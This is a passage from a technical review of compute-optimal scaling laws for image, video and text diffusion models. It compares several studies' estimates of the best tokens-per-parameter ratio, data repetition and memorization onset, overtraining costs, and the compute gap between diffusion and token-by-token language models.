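4. At a fixed budget, they compared the losses that these laws predict and picked the ratio with the lowest one.

The lowest point was close to 200 image tokens per parameter at all but the smallest budgets. This is ten times the usual figure for language models. It also hardly changed with the budget, as equal scaling requires. Their fitted laws are

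N_opt = 0.0301 × C^0.4951

D_opt = 3.776 × C^0.5049

Both leave out the outlying 60-million-parameter model. Including it lowers the best ratio from 199 to 186 and *a* from 0.495 to 0.485. Leaving out any one of the other models gives ratios between 188 and 207.

The choice of loss matters more. With the raw training loss instead of the smoother evaluation loss, the best ratio was 227 without the smallest model and 189 with it, and a was 0.54 and 0.40 respectively. Chickering and colleagues reasonably did not use these noisier fits, but the fits show how much the even split depends on smooth measurements. Evaluation noise alone gives the ratio a 68% range of 180 to 270. "About 200" is a fair description, but the true value could easily be 250.

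Chickering and colleagues also doubled the batch size whenever they doubled the number of parameters, and kept the number of updates roughly constant. Based on the batch sizes they list, every model reaches 200 tokens per parameter after 90,000 to 100,000 updates. If the best stopping point depended on the number of updates rather than the number of tokens, the results would look much the same, with a constant ratio and an a of about 0.5, because the batch grew with the model. They say they did not study the scaling of batch size. Chimera's similar exponents give some support to the even split, but not to the figure of 200.

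### Why one study found 0.57 and the others about 0.50

Liang and colleagues count text as well as image tokens, but this does not explain the difference in exponents. Each of their examples has 377 tokens, with 256 for the image, 120 for the caption and 1 for the timestep. Because the proportion is the same in every example, counting only image tokens multiplies every D by 0.68 and leaves the exponent unchanged. Chickering and colleagues also note that the exponents of the two studies can be compared, but not the constants.

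How compute is counted could slightly affect the exponents. By Liang and colleagues' formula, comparing tokens with one another adds about 22% to the compute of the best model at their lowest budget and 10% at their highest. Including or ignoring this added compute could change an exponent by less than 0.03, which isn't enough to explain a difference of 0.07.

The narrow range of budgets is a more serious weakness. The largest fitted budget is only 60 times the smallest, and the best model size grows about tenfold over that range. An error of only about a third in the ratio between the best sizes at the two ends would turn a true exponent of 0.50 into 0.57. Over Abra's thousandfold range, the error would have to be about 60%. Liang and colleagues also report that the parabola fitted poorly at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, their lowest budget. The largest models had hardly begun to train there, since the budget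 allowed only about 260 updates for a model with 15 layers.

A narrow range can make the exponent inaccurate, but it doesn't explain the source of the error or why the exponent would be too high. Tuning can explain both. Without transfer, Chimera's exponent was 0.58 or 0.59, close to Liang and colleagues' 0.568, even though its runs covered far more compute. Porian and colleagues' language models are an even closer parallel. Their a fell from 0.57 to 0.50 once each model size had its own batch size and optimizer settings, which Liang and colleagues kept fixed.

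A result from video also counts against low budgets as the only explanation. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) used budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, almost the same as Liang and colleagues', but with tuned settings, and got an *a* of 0.41.

Bad tuning is probably the main reason for the higher exponent, and the narrow range made the fit more sensitive to it. The evidence is circumstantial, because nobody has retrained Liang and colleagues' models with transferred settings. Their second architecture had an exponent of 0.54 under the same tuning policy, so part of the gap may come from the architecture.

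### The two laws at larger budgets

The difference between the exponents has no noticeable effect on the laws' predictions at some budgets and a large effect at others. The table shows values calculated from both published formulas at 10²¹ FLOPs, near the budget of Liang and colleagues' test, and at 10²⁴ FLOPs.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Law | Best model size | Tokens as the study counts them | Image tokens | Image tokens per parameter |
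|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Liang and colleagues | 766 million | 219 billion | 149 billion | 195 |
| 10²¹ | Chickering and colleagues | 751 million | 151 billion | 151 billion | 201 |
| 10²⁴ | Liang and colleagues | 38.8 billion | 4.3 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 76 |
| 10²⁴ | Chickering and colleagues | 23.0 billion | 5.0 trillion | 5.0 trillion | 216 |

At 10²¹ FLOPs, the two laws give nearly the same optimal model size and, if text tokens are excluded, nearly the same number of image tokens. The older study therefore supports the claim that, at least at this scale, image models need far more tokens per parameter than language models.

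The match is partly luck, because Liang and colleagues trained on smaller images, for which Chickering and colleagues put the best ratio at about 165. The two studies also measure compute differently. Liang and colleagues include operations on text tokens, while Chickering and colleagues count only those on image tokens. Chickering and colleagues also use the network's actual number of operations, which is about 1.5 times 6ND.

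At 10²⁴ FLOPs, Liang and colleagues' law gives an optimal model 1.7 times larger than Abra's law does, with well under half as many image tokens per parameter. Neither law has much support at this budget, which is 100 times Abra's largest and more than 600 times that of Liang and colleagues' test. Choosing the wrong law would probably waste less compute than the gap suggests. If Chimera's fitted formula held at this scale, a model 1.7 times too large would need about 9% more compute to reach the same loss as one of the best size.

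### How many tokens per parameter Chimera implies

Ge and colleagues emphasize the exponents, but their fitted formula also implies a best ratio of tokens to parameters. The calculation uses the same condition as for Chinchilla:

0.315 × 5.28 / N^0.315 = 0.336 × 33.8 / D^0.336

For a billion active parameters, the left side is 0.00243. Dividing by 0.336 × 33.8, or 11.36, gives 1 / D^0.336 = 0.000214, so D is about 83 billion. The best ratio is therefore about 83 image tokens per active parameter. It falls slowly as models grow, from about 96 at 100 million active parameters to about 72 at 10 billion.

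This ratio assumes that D counts tokens, as the formula C ≈ 6ND requires. Ge and colleagues also describe D as the number of "visual latent positions" processed. If that meant positions in the compressed image before the network groups them in fours, the ratio would be only about 21, the same as for language models. Counting tokens fits the rest of the paper much better, but the ratio is sensitive to this definition.

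Chimera's 83 tokens per parameter is about four times the usual figure for language models and less than half of Abra's 200. Resolution explains part of the gap with Abra, since Chimera used 256-pixel images and is more fairly compared with Abra's 165. The gap may also exist because N means something different in a network with experts. Chimera's model with 999 million active parameters has 5.25 billion in total, and dividing 83 billion tokens by the total gives only 16 tokens per parameter. Active parameters are the right count for measuring compute, but the unused experts still add capacity, so neither count is exactly equivalent to N in an ordinary network like Abra.

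The disagreement has only a small effect on training. By Chimera's formula, using 200 tokens per parameter when 83 is best raises the loss by about 0.1%, which about 6% more compute would make up. Because the loss curve is so flat near its minimum, the exact minimum is also hard to find. There is good evidence that the best ratio for these image models is several times 20, but not enough to treat 200 as a constant, as developers often treat 20.

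### What the three studies held fixed

Each study fitted its laws with one optimizer, a version of Adam. Ge and colleagues also tried Muon, a newer optimizer popular for language models, but it gave a higher loss than Adam at every scale they tested, despite considerable tuning. Chickering and colleagues note that newer optimizers seem to lower the loss of language models without changing the best ratio of tokens to parameters. It is unknown whether the same is true for image diffusion.

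Chickering and colleagues could not check Chimera's separate exponents for parameters and data, because the Chinchilla formula had no unique fit to Abra's losses. One likely reason is that they had six model sizes, compared with Chimera's 29.

Each study also used a single image encoder, the network that compresses pictures before the diffusion model processes them. Liang and colleagues took theirs from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Ge and colleagues from the video model Wan 2.1, and Chickering and colleagues from the image model FLUX. A token covers the same area of the picture in all three, but the encoders can store different amounts of detail in it. An encoder that keeps more detail gives the diffusion model more to learn from each token, which could well change how many tokens the model needs.

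## How much data image diffusion models can use

The ratio of 200 tokens per parameter counts every image token a model processes, including repeats of the same picture, so it does not show how many different pictures a developer has to collect. The largest model that Chickering and colleagues trained, with 1.97 billion parameters, reached this ratio after about 394 billion tokens, or 385 million images at 1,024 tokens each. The training collection held only 100 million images, so the model went through it 3.85 times. The 500-million-parameter model needed just under one pass, and the smallest model about an eighth of one.

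Only the two largest Abra models had therefore repeated any images by that point. If the repeats had harmed the largest model, they would have made high ratios look worse than they are, and removing that model should have raised the estimated optimal ratio. Removing it instead lowered the estimate slightly, from 199 to 195. So four passes over 100 million images seem to do little harm, although Chickering and colleagues did not test this by varying the size of the collection.

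### Experiments that restrict the number of images

Kaplan and colleagues derived their data scaling law by training one large network on subsets of different sizes and stopping each run when the test loss stopped falling. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment for a large image diffusion model, so there is no equivalent of their 0.095 exponent for these models. Several studies are similar, but each differs in an important way.

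Liang and colleagues tested whether their scaling laws hold on ImageNet, which has only about 1.3 million photographs. The loss still followed a power law in compute for budgets from 2 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. If the best model sizes were the same as in their main study, these runs made roughly 17 to 73 passes over the photographs. But they didn't vary the number of photographs, so the test gives no exponent for dataset size. Their usual measure, the training loss, can also keep falling while a model memorizes its data.

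*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes training the Stable Diffusion 2 architecture on random subsets of 1.1 billion, 90 million, 10 million and 1 million captioned web images. The measure was FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. FID on COCO photographs was about the same for the three larger sets and got worse only at 1 million. One possible reason, suggested in the paper, is that the model was too small to benefit from more images.

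Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, ran a similar test with a more recent design. Each model trained for 500,000 updates on batches of 512 images, or 256 million images in total. They first cut ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet, from 13.7 million images to 0.4 million, which raised the number of passes from about 19 to 640. Scores fell only slightly, especially when each image had five different captions. At 0.1 million images, or 2,560 passes, they fell substantially. The researchers then tried the same thing with a mixture of 11 collections:

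| Distinct images | Average passes | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench | LongText-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.1 million | 2.9 | 85.56 | 58.7 | 0.384 |
| 11.0 million | 23 | 85.34 | 57.7 | 0.384 |
| 4.4 million | 58 | 84.67 | 57.7 | 0.382 |
| 1.1 million | 233 | 84.71 | 57.4 | 0.349 |

The first two benchmarks mainly measure how well a picture matches a detailed prompt, and the third measures how well the model draws text. An 80-fold cut in distinct images lowered the first two scores by only about one point. But these benchmarks would probably not detect some kinds of damage, because a model could draw less varied pictures or copy parts of its training images and still follow the prompt.

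The experiment most similar to Kaplan and colleagues' also measures held-out loss, but on video. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 135-million-parameter diffusion model on 12.5 million short driving clips, counting repeats. They drew the clips from pools ranging from 5.5 to 5,500 hours of footage. With the full pool, the model made about two passes and reached a loss of 0.0939. With 55 hours and nearly 200 passes, the loss was 0.0980. With 5.5 hours and nearly 2,000 passes, the loss was much higher.

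Besnier and colleagues call repetition harmless below roughly 200 passes, which slightly understates its effect. Removing 99% of the footage raised the loss by 0.0041, about three-quarters of the difference between their 135-million-parameter model and one with 63 million parameters. Their runs and those of Zeng and colleagues also had a fixed length, so models with very small pools kept training after they began to overfit. Early stopping would probably have improved the results for the smallest pools.

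One small experiment does use early stopping. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) reports that on subsets of CIFAR-10, FID gets worse late in training, and that the problem becomes serious as the subset shrinks, so it keeps the checkpoint with the best FID for each subset. Kaplan and colleagues used the same design with loss instead of FID, but CIFAR-10's tiny images are a poor guide to how much data a text-to-image model needs.

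### Better captions and cleaner images

Developers may gain more from improving the images they have than from adding more. In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Amazon compared collections of up to 610 million images. Their main measure was TIFA, in which a separate model answers questions about a generated picture to check whether it matches the prompt. They started with 1 billion web images and filtered out duplicates, small pictures and unattractive ones, leaving 250 million. A model trained on the filtered set had a similar TIFA score to one trained on all 1 billion, and its pictures scored higher for attractiveness.

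A captioning model then wrote five descriptions of each image, and one of these replaced the original caption half the time. After 250,000 updates, TIFA rose from 0.810 to 0.835, and a score that predicts human preferences rose from 0.345 to 0.524. FID, for which lower is better, worsened from 17.9 to 18.9. The better captions therefore made pictures match their prompts more closely but did not make the pictures more like real photographs.

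Adding a second collection of 360 million images, also with synthetic captions, helped further. One model reached a TIFA score of 0.82 in 100,000 updates, 2.5 times faster than with the first collection alone. At 2,048 images per update, it had processed 205 million images by then, fewer than the first collection contains, so training on the first collection alone would not yet have required repeats. The early lead must therefore come from what the new images and captions were like.

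Li and colleagues measured data in image-noun pairs, counting each different noun in an image's captions once. Their fitted law for TIFA is

S = 0.64 × D^0.03

where D is in millions of pairs. Doubling D raises the score by about 2%. A richer caption adds pairs without adding an image, and synthetic captions took the first collection from 1.8 billion pairs to 3.2 billion. But pairs are not interchangeable. The unfiltered billion images had 7.1 billion pairs, almost as many as the 7.3 billion in the combined collection with synthetic captions, and did much worse. The law also rests on a handful of datasets and cannot hold indefinitely, because TIFA cannot exceed 1.

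Liang and colleagues kept the images fixed and changed only the captions. With detailed descriptions, FID fell as C^(−0.234), where C is compute, and with short lists of tags it fell as C^(−0.216). Ten times the compute would lower FID by 42% with the descriptions and 39% with the tags. This small difference would grow with compute because it is in the exponent.

In tests by Zeng and colleagues, training on long captions gave better results than training on short ones only when the prompts were also long. They trained models on different mixtures of long and short captions and tested them on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers and colours. On GenEval's short prompts, the model trained only on long captions scored 0.17, compared with 0.47 for the one trained only on short captions. When a language model first expanded the prompts into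 paragraphs, the scores were 0.73 and 0.60 respectively.

### Repeated text and repeated images

Language models seem to tolerate much less repetition. According to *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a text are nearly as good as fresh text. They replaced the amount of data in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount, D′:

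D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

U is the number of distinct tokens, E is the number of passes, and R is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. D′ never exceeds (1 + R) × U, however large E is. If R were 15, for example, four passes would be worth as much as 3.7 × U fresh tokens, and 100 passes only 16 × U. If R were 500, 100 passes would be worth 91 × U.

The formula assumes that repeated data can become worthless but not harmful. As a result, it predicts too low a loss after many passes, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports. The extra loss grew faster than linearly with the number of repeats, and grew more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* reports that the safe number of passes increases with the amount of text, so four is not a universal limit.

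In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to text diffusion models, which learn by restoring partly corrupted text, often with random words hidden. They concluded that these models get more out of repeated text than ordinary language models do. Besnier and colleagues suggest that their own video models tolerate repetition because every pass uses new random noise and a new timestep. The network gets a different problem from the same clip each time, while an ordinary language model gets the same words with the same answers.

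The studies that found limits of four passes over text and 200 over video used different models and different standards of harm, so the gap between them is not a measured ratio. It still suggests that Abra's four to eight passes are well within the safe range. Larger models need more data, however. At 200 tokens per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model would make 39 passes over Abra's 100 million images.

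### When a model starts to copy

A diffusion model trained on the same images enough times eventually reproduces them, because only a model that memorizes its finite training set can reach the lowest possible loss on it. An image classifier can memorize every training example and still classify new images well. But as Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, a diffusion model that has fully memorized its data no longer generates anything new.

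In practice, training usually ends long before that. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that models begin to produce good images after a training time that does not depend on the size of the dataset. The models begin to copy training images later, after a time that grows in proportion to the number of those images. A larger dataset therefore gives developers a longer period in which to stop training after the images become good and before copying begins. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same roughly linear growth in the time before copying, even in networks large enough to memorize the whole dataset.

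Marion and Wu tested this on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 2,048 to 16,384 images. They counted copying as starting when the loss on new images diverged from the loss on training images. When they measured training time in passes through the dataset (updates times batch size, divided by dataset size), the loss curves lined up until that point. For a given model and learning rate, copying therefore starts after roughly the same number of passes, however many images there are.

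Suppose copying begins after 1,000 passes through the data. With 2,048 images and batches of 16, that would take 128,000 updates. With 100 million images and batches of 1,024, it would take about 98 million, some 500 times as many as an Abra run. Marion and Wu consider this enough to explain why large models rarely copy. But among their own models, which ranged from 3 million to 201 million parameters, the larger ones began copying sooner, and nobody has measured the onset for models with billions of parameters. A model also trains far more often on an image with many duplicates in the collection than on the average image, so it could copy that image much earlier.

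Larger models also need more training images to avoid copying them, according to Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*. They trained models with 7 million to 83 million parameters on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet pictures. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. For each model size they fitted a critical number of images, which rose roughly in proportion to the network's width. With far fewer images than that, nearly every generated picture was a copy. At a quarter of the critical number, about half were copies, and just above it none were.

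Just after copying stopped, the pictures were new but blurred, and FID got worse before improving again as the researchers added images. Pai and colleagues explain the later improvement by how much a generated picture reveals about which training set the model saw. In their theory, once copying stops, this information falls in inverse proportion to the number of training images. They fitted this relation to three smaller model sizes and used it to forecast the largest model's results with 250,000 images. The forecast FID was within 15% of the measured one, and the model produced no copies, as predicted. This is a scaling law for distinct images, but it covers only small models without captions, and the critical number of images presumably rises if training lasts longer.

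FID does not detect when a model copies its training images. Marion and Wu found almost no difference between FID measured against training images and FID measured against new ones, even as their models began copying. The flat FID results on web-image subsets therefore do not rule out copying. Models can overfit large datasets too. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), Nichol and Dhariwal were surprised to see FID get worse late in training on 64-pixel ImageNet. Switching off random parts of the network delayed the problem but did not prevent it. They advised developers to stop training early and use any further compute for a larger model.

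### What overtraining costs

Chickering and colleagues describe overtraining (giving a model more data than is optimal for its size) as nearly harmless for image diffusion models. With compute held fixed, doubling the number of tokens per parameter requires about 29% fewer parameters and 41% more tokens. This raised Abra's loss by less than 0.5%. In a suite of language models published by Gadre and colleagues, it raised the largest model's loss by about 4%, nearly 20 times as much, which implies that Abra's loss rose by about 0.2%.

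These percentages are misleading because the two kinds of loss respond so differently to compute. Abra's loss falls so slowly that a 1% reduction takes twice the compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' law for language, it takes only 22% more. The fairer comparison is how much extra compute would make up for each penalty. If loss falls as C^(−α), a penalty of p requires (1 + p)^(1/α) times the compute:

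| Penalty for doubling tokens per parameter | Exponent used | Extra compute to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Abra, upper limit of 0.5% | 0.014 | 43% |
| Abra, implied value of 0.2% | 0.014 | 15% |
| Language suite, 4% | 0.050 | 119% |

Abra's other fitted law, with an exponent of 0.037 and a high floor, gives results within a percentage point of these at 10²¹ FLOPs. The language figure is rougher because it applies Kaplan and colleagues' exponent to another group's models. Overtraining still seems to take less extra compute for images than for language, but by a factor of about 3 to 8 instead of nearly 20. Using 15% to 43% more compute is significant on a large training run, though it could be worthwhile for a model that is 29% smaller.

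The 4% penalty may also be a poor guide to language models in general. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the exponents for parameters and data are both about 0.35, so doubling the ratio of data to parameters raises the parameter term by 13% and lowers the data term by 11%. Because the two terms are about equal at the optimum, the reducible loss rises by only 0.8%, and about 4% more compute would offset that. Chimera's formula for images gives nearly the same result, again about 4% more compute. By these two formulas, language and image models are equally sensitive to the ratio, and both are less sensitive than Abra's own numbers suggest. The 4% penalty comes from a curve drawn between a limited number of finished runs, so it deserves less weight than a formula fitted to hundreds of points.

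Chickering and colleagues also report that undertraining is catastrophic, and advise developers to choose a smaller model if in doubt. The Chinchilla formula, by contrast, predicts that halving the ratio of tokens to parameters does about as much harm as doubling it. The design of Abra may explain part of the difference. Its batch size grew with the model, so a run of any size had made only about 25,000 updates at 50 tokens per parameter. Some of the damage could therefore come from too few updates, which a smaller batch would fix, rather than too little data.

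### Larger pictures need fewer images

Resolution changes how many images a given number of tokens represents. Chickering and colleagues trained models with 120 million, 250 million and 500 million parameters at each of four image sizes. The models were too small to fit the allocation exponents cleanly, so they assumed that parameters and tokens should grow equally and estimated only the best ratio between them. The last two columns extend their ratios to a 1-billion-parameter model, assuming square images and one token for each 16-by-16-pixel patch.

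| Image size in pixels | Tokens per image | Best tokens per parameter | Tokens for 1 billion parameters | Images for 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 256 | 165 | 165 billion | 645 million |
| 384 × 384 | 576 | 202 | 202 billion | 351 million |
| 512 × 512 | 1,024 | 235 | 235 billion | 229 million |
| 768 × 768 | 2,304 | 247 | 247 billion | 107 million |

From the lowest resolution to the highest, the tokens per image rise ninefold but the best ratio rises only 1.5-fold, so the model needs about a sixth as many images. This is probably because each token covers a smaller part of the scene and adds less information. The researchers also shifted training towards noisier timesteps as resolution increased, which could have changed the best ratio by itself. The difference between the 512-pixel estimate of 235 and the main study's estimate of about 200 gives an idea of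 how uncertain these ratios are.

Chickering and colleagues conclude that compute limits high-resolution training more than data does. Their figures are for models trained at one resolution from the start, but developers commonly train on small images first and switch to larger ones near the end. Zeng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way, using at most 1 million suitable images from each collection for the 512- and 1,024-pixel stages. The finished model was competitive with leading models on five benchmarks at 1,024 pixels.

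## Whether the differences come from images or from diffusion

Image diffusion models need several times more tokens per parameter than language models, but the two differ in two ways: image diffusion models learn from images instead of text, and they learn to remove noise instead of predicting the next token. Researchers have also built models with only one of these differences, which either predict images one token at a time or generate text with diffusion.

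| Case | Exponent a for model size | Best tokens per parameter | How fast the loss falls with compute (exponent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, token by token | about 0.50 | about 20 word pieces | 0.06 without a floor, 0.18 above one |
| Text, diffusion | probably similar | 4 to 12 times the figure for token-by-token text | 0.06 to 0.07 without a floor |
| Images, token by token | 0.55 | 200 to 400 pixels | 0.10 to 0.19 above a floor |
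| Images, diffusion | 0.48 to 0.52 | about 80 to 200 patches | 0.03 without a floor, 0.16 above one |

The exponent a is close to one half in every careful measurement. The number of tokens per parameter varies much more, and using images and using diffusion both seem to raise it.

### Images predicted token by token

Later in 2020, OpenAI extended its language study to other kinds of data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) shrank about 100 million web images to at most 32 by 32 pixels and listed the pixels row by row, with three tokens per pixel, one for each colour. They also used a separate network to compress 64-by-64-pixel images into either 256 or 1,024 codes, each chosen from a fixed list. They then trained a transformer to predict the next colour value or code, using the same cross-entropy loss as a language model.

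They fitted a power law plus a floor to each kind of data except text, for which they could not estimate a floor. The last column below is calculated from their law for the best model size, at a budget of 1 PF-day (8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs).

| Data | Loss exponent for model size | Loss exponent for compute | Exponent a | Tokens per parameter at 1 PF-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.73 | 9 |
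| 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 150 |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 330 |
| 64 × 64 pixels as 256 codes | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 180 |
| 64 × 64 pixels as 1,024 codes | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 210 |
| 32 × 32 pixels after a caption | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 210 |
| Video, 16 frames of 256 codes | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 160 |

Henighan and colleagues emphasized that a was about 0.7 for every kind of data. Later work lowered the value for text to about 0.5. The image experiments by Henighan and colleagues shared several features with the 2020 language study, such as leaving out the embedding parameters. The similarity between kinds of data has held up better than the value of 0.7.

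The last column is more relevant here. At the same budget, images and video needed at least 17 times as many tokens per parameter as text. They still needed at least 10 times as many if the figure for text is raised to 15, which follows from Kaplan and colleagues' correction for batch size. None of these models used diffusion. The best number of tokens per parameter depends on the budget. When a is 0.7, ten times the compute cuts it by 60%. But 1 PF-day is within the range of budgets used for Abra, where the best ratio was about 200 tokens per parameter.

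For 8-pixel images, the fitted floor was 602 nats per image. Under the fitted law, a model trained with 1 PF-day would be only about 4 nats above that floor, so it would have learned nearly everything there is to learn about images this small. For 32-pixel images, the same compute would leave a model about 440 nats above a floor of 6,806.

Image models did best when their width was about 5 times their number of layers, a ratio at least ten times smaller than the best one for language models.

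Yan, Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, used the IsoFLOP method to revisit scaling in models trained on pixels. They trained 35 models at each of three resolutions on a collection of 300 million images, treating each pixel as a single token, with budgets of up to 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs at 32 by 32 pixels. They argue that Henighan and colleagues overestimated the benefit of larger models by taking losses from partway through long runs, the same criticism that Hoffmann and colleagues had made of the language study.

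At that resolution, the best model size grew as C^0.55 and the best number of tokens as C^0.45. The best ratio was over 400 tokens per parameter within the range they tested, and it falls slowly as compute budgets grow. They estimate that even beyond 10²¹ FLOPs, pixels need 10 to 20 times as many tokens per parameter as text, hence the figure of 200 to 400.

Every model had the same batch size and peak learning rate. In Chimera's experiment, using one learning rate for all sizes raised the exponent a by 0.08 to 0.10, so the true exponent for pixels could well be 0.5 or lower.

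The best ratio also depends on what the model is for. Yan and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other measures: how well a simple classifier could recognize objects from the model's internal features, and how realistically the model filled in the missing half of a picture. Their projections for 10²² FLOPs imply about 175 pixels per parameter for recognition and about 1,370 for filling in. These are long extrapolations, but an eightfold difference on the same images shows that the best ratio doesn't depend on the data alone.

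In the same projections, raising the resolution from 16 to 64 pixels a side increased a from about 0.45 to 0.58 for filling in and from 0.46 to 0.66 for recognition. For larger images, more of any extra compute should therefore go into model size. These results give some reason to doubt the equal split that Chickering and colleagues assumed at every resolution when they estimated Abra's best ratios.

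Image models can also avoid diffusion without predicting pixels in rows. The models in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) predict a coarse version of the whole picture, then finer and finer ones. Their loss also followed power laws in model size and compute, across 12 sizes from 18 million to 2 billion parameters.

### Text generated by diffusion

Masked diffusion, the most common kind of text diffusion, adds noise by hiding tokens. For each training passage, the program picks a random fraction and hides roughly that share of the tokens, and the model predicts the hidden ones from the rest. On average half the tokens are hidden, so the model makes half as many predictions per passage as a token-by-token model. To write new text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills in several at a time.

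This speeds up generation but increases the compute needed for training. Researchers measure the increase as a compute multiple, which is how many times as much compute a diffusion model needs to reach the same loss as a token-by-token model. Nie and colleagues estimated it at about 16 in a widely cited 2025 study.

Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reproduced that figure at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. A less noisy version of the training loss lowered it to 14. The multiple was 23 for a method that replaces words with random ones instead of hiding them, and 32 for a third design. For all of these methods, the loss fell with compute at about the same rate as in token-by-token training. At the same budget, the best diffusion models were about half the size of the best token-by-token models.

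At a fixed budget, a model half the size can process about twice as many tokens, so it has about four times as many tokens per parameter. Quadrupling the usual ratio of 20 would give about 80, close to Chimera's 83 for images. Diffusion can therefore raise the ratio substantially even when the data are ordinary text.

The closest match to image diffusion is continuous diffusion, in which each token becomes a short list of numbers and the noise is random numbers added to them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained such models in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, using the same data and budgets as Sahoo and colleagues. An earlier study had reported a multiple of 64 for this approach. With an updated network, Yang and colleagues got 27, or 20 if the model could also use its own first guess as an input. Their best models had 3.4 times fewer parameters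 than token-by-token models, which implies about 12 times as many tokens per parameter. If token-by-token models use 20 tokens per parameter, these models would use about 230, slightly more than Abra's figure.

### Revising the 16-fold estimate

The multiples above compare a token-by-token model's exact loss with an upper limit on a diffusion model's true loss. For masked diffusion, this limit equals the average loss over every possible order of filling in the words, although in practice the model fills in the words it is most confident about first.

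Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, calculated the exact loss for the order the model really uses. They trained about 1,700 models and then changed the design in steps:

| Scoring and design | Compute multiple at 10²⁰ FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Upper limit on the loss, whole passage at once | 17.8 |
| Exact loss, same models | 12.8 |
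| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, with separate networks for finished and hidden text | 7.8 |
| The same with blocks of 8 | 4.6 |
| The same with blocks of 4 | 3.0 |

The first step leaves the models unchanged, so more than a quarter of the original gap came from the scoring. The later steps are harder to interpret because a model that works in blocks generates them from left to right and uses diffusion only within each one. With blocks of a single token, it would be a token-by-token model. The multiple of 3.0 is therefore partly the result of using less diffusion, and 12.8 is the better figure for a comparison with image models, which generate the whole picture at once.

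Even the largest multiple corresponds to a modest difference in loss, because language loss falls slowly as compute increases. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the fitted laws give a loss of 2.38 nats for token-by-token training and 2.83 nats, or 19% higher, for masked diffusion with the old scoring.

For text, Wang and colleagues found a compute exponent of 0.062 with token-by-token training and between 0.062 and 0.066 with diffusion. Masked diffusion had the steepest slope, but at these rates it would not catch up with token-by-token training until more than 10³⁵ FLOPs, so the gap is effectively a constant factor. Liang and colleagues found a much smaller exponent of 0.027 for images. Since diffusion did not flatten the curve for text, it probably isn't why the image curve is so flat. The squared-error loss and its floor are more likely explanations.

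To test the laws, three kinds of model were trained with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, three times the largest budget used in the fits. All three ended with a loss about 1.1% higher than predicted, probably because the fitted laws didn't include a minimum loss above zero. The differences in loss between the models were almost exactly as predicted. In one case, the difference was 0.262 nats and the prediction was 0.257.

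These runs also give another estimate of the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The predicted best size was between 1.7 and 2.7 billion parameters for token-by-token training, and between 0.8 and 1.2 billion for the block models with two networks. The middle size in each group gives roughly 10 tokens per parameter for token-by-token training and 50 for the block models. All the models shared one learning rate and batch size, so the best sizes could change with better tuning.

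### Video as a further change of data

Video diffusion uses the same training method on another kind of data. Ge and colleagues repeated their Chimera study on low-resolution video, with 30 runs at the same 29 model sizes. The exponent a was 0.564 from the training-curve envelope, 0.555 from IsoFLOP profiles and 0.544 from the fitted formula, compared with 0.48 to 0.52 for images. Ge and colleagues suggest that a video model also has to learn how objects and cameras move, which could make extra parameters more useful than extra data.

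The difference is small and the evidence for it is fairly weak. Refitting the formula to random subsets of the model sizes gave a range of 0.47 to 0.80, because the runs covered only a fivefold range of training tokens. The formula itself is

L = 0.124 + 8.07 / N^0.330 + 145.2 / D^0.394

For a billion active parameters, this formula gives a best ratio of 83 tokens per parameter, the same as Chimera's figure for images. The match is partly coincidence, since the video ratio falls faster than the image ratio as models grow, from about 120 at 100 million parameters to 57 at 10 billion. A video token also covers four frames instead of one. Still, there is no sign that moving from images to video changes the data requirement as much as moving from text to images does.

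*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* gives a lower exponent, 0.41, so the video studies disagree even on whether the value is above or below one half. The study fitted rules for the best batch size and learning rate to models with 17 million to 260 million parameters, then checked them at 1.07 billion. At the compute budget of Meta's Movie Gen, a video model with 30 billion parameters, the law fitted with tuned settings gave a model size 39.9% smaller than a law fitted with fixed settings, for similar performance. Ge and colleagues found the same bias for images.

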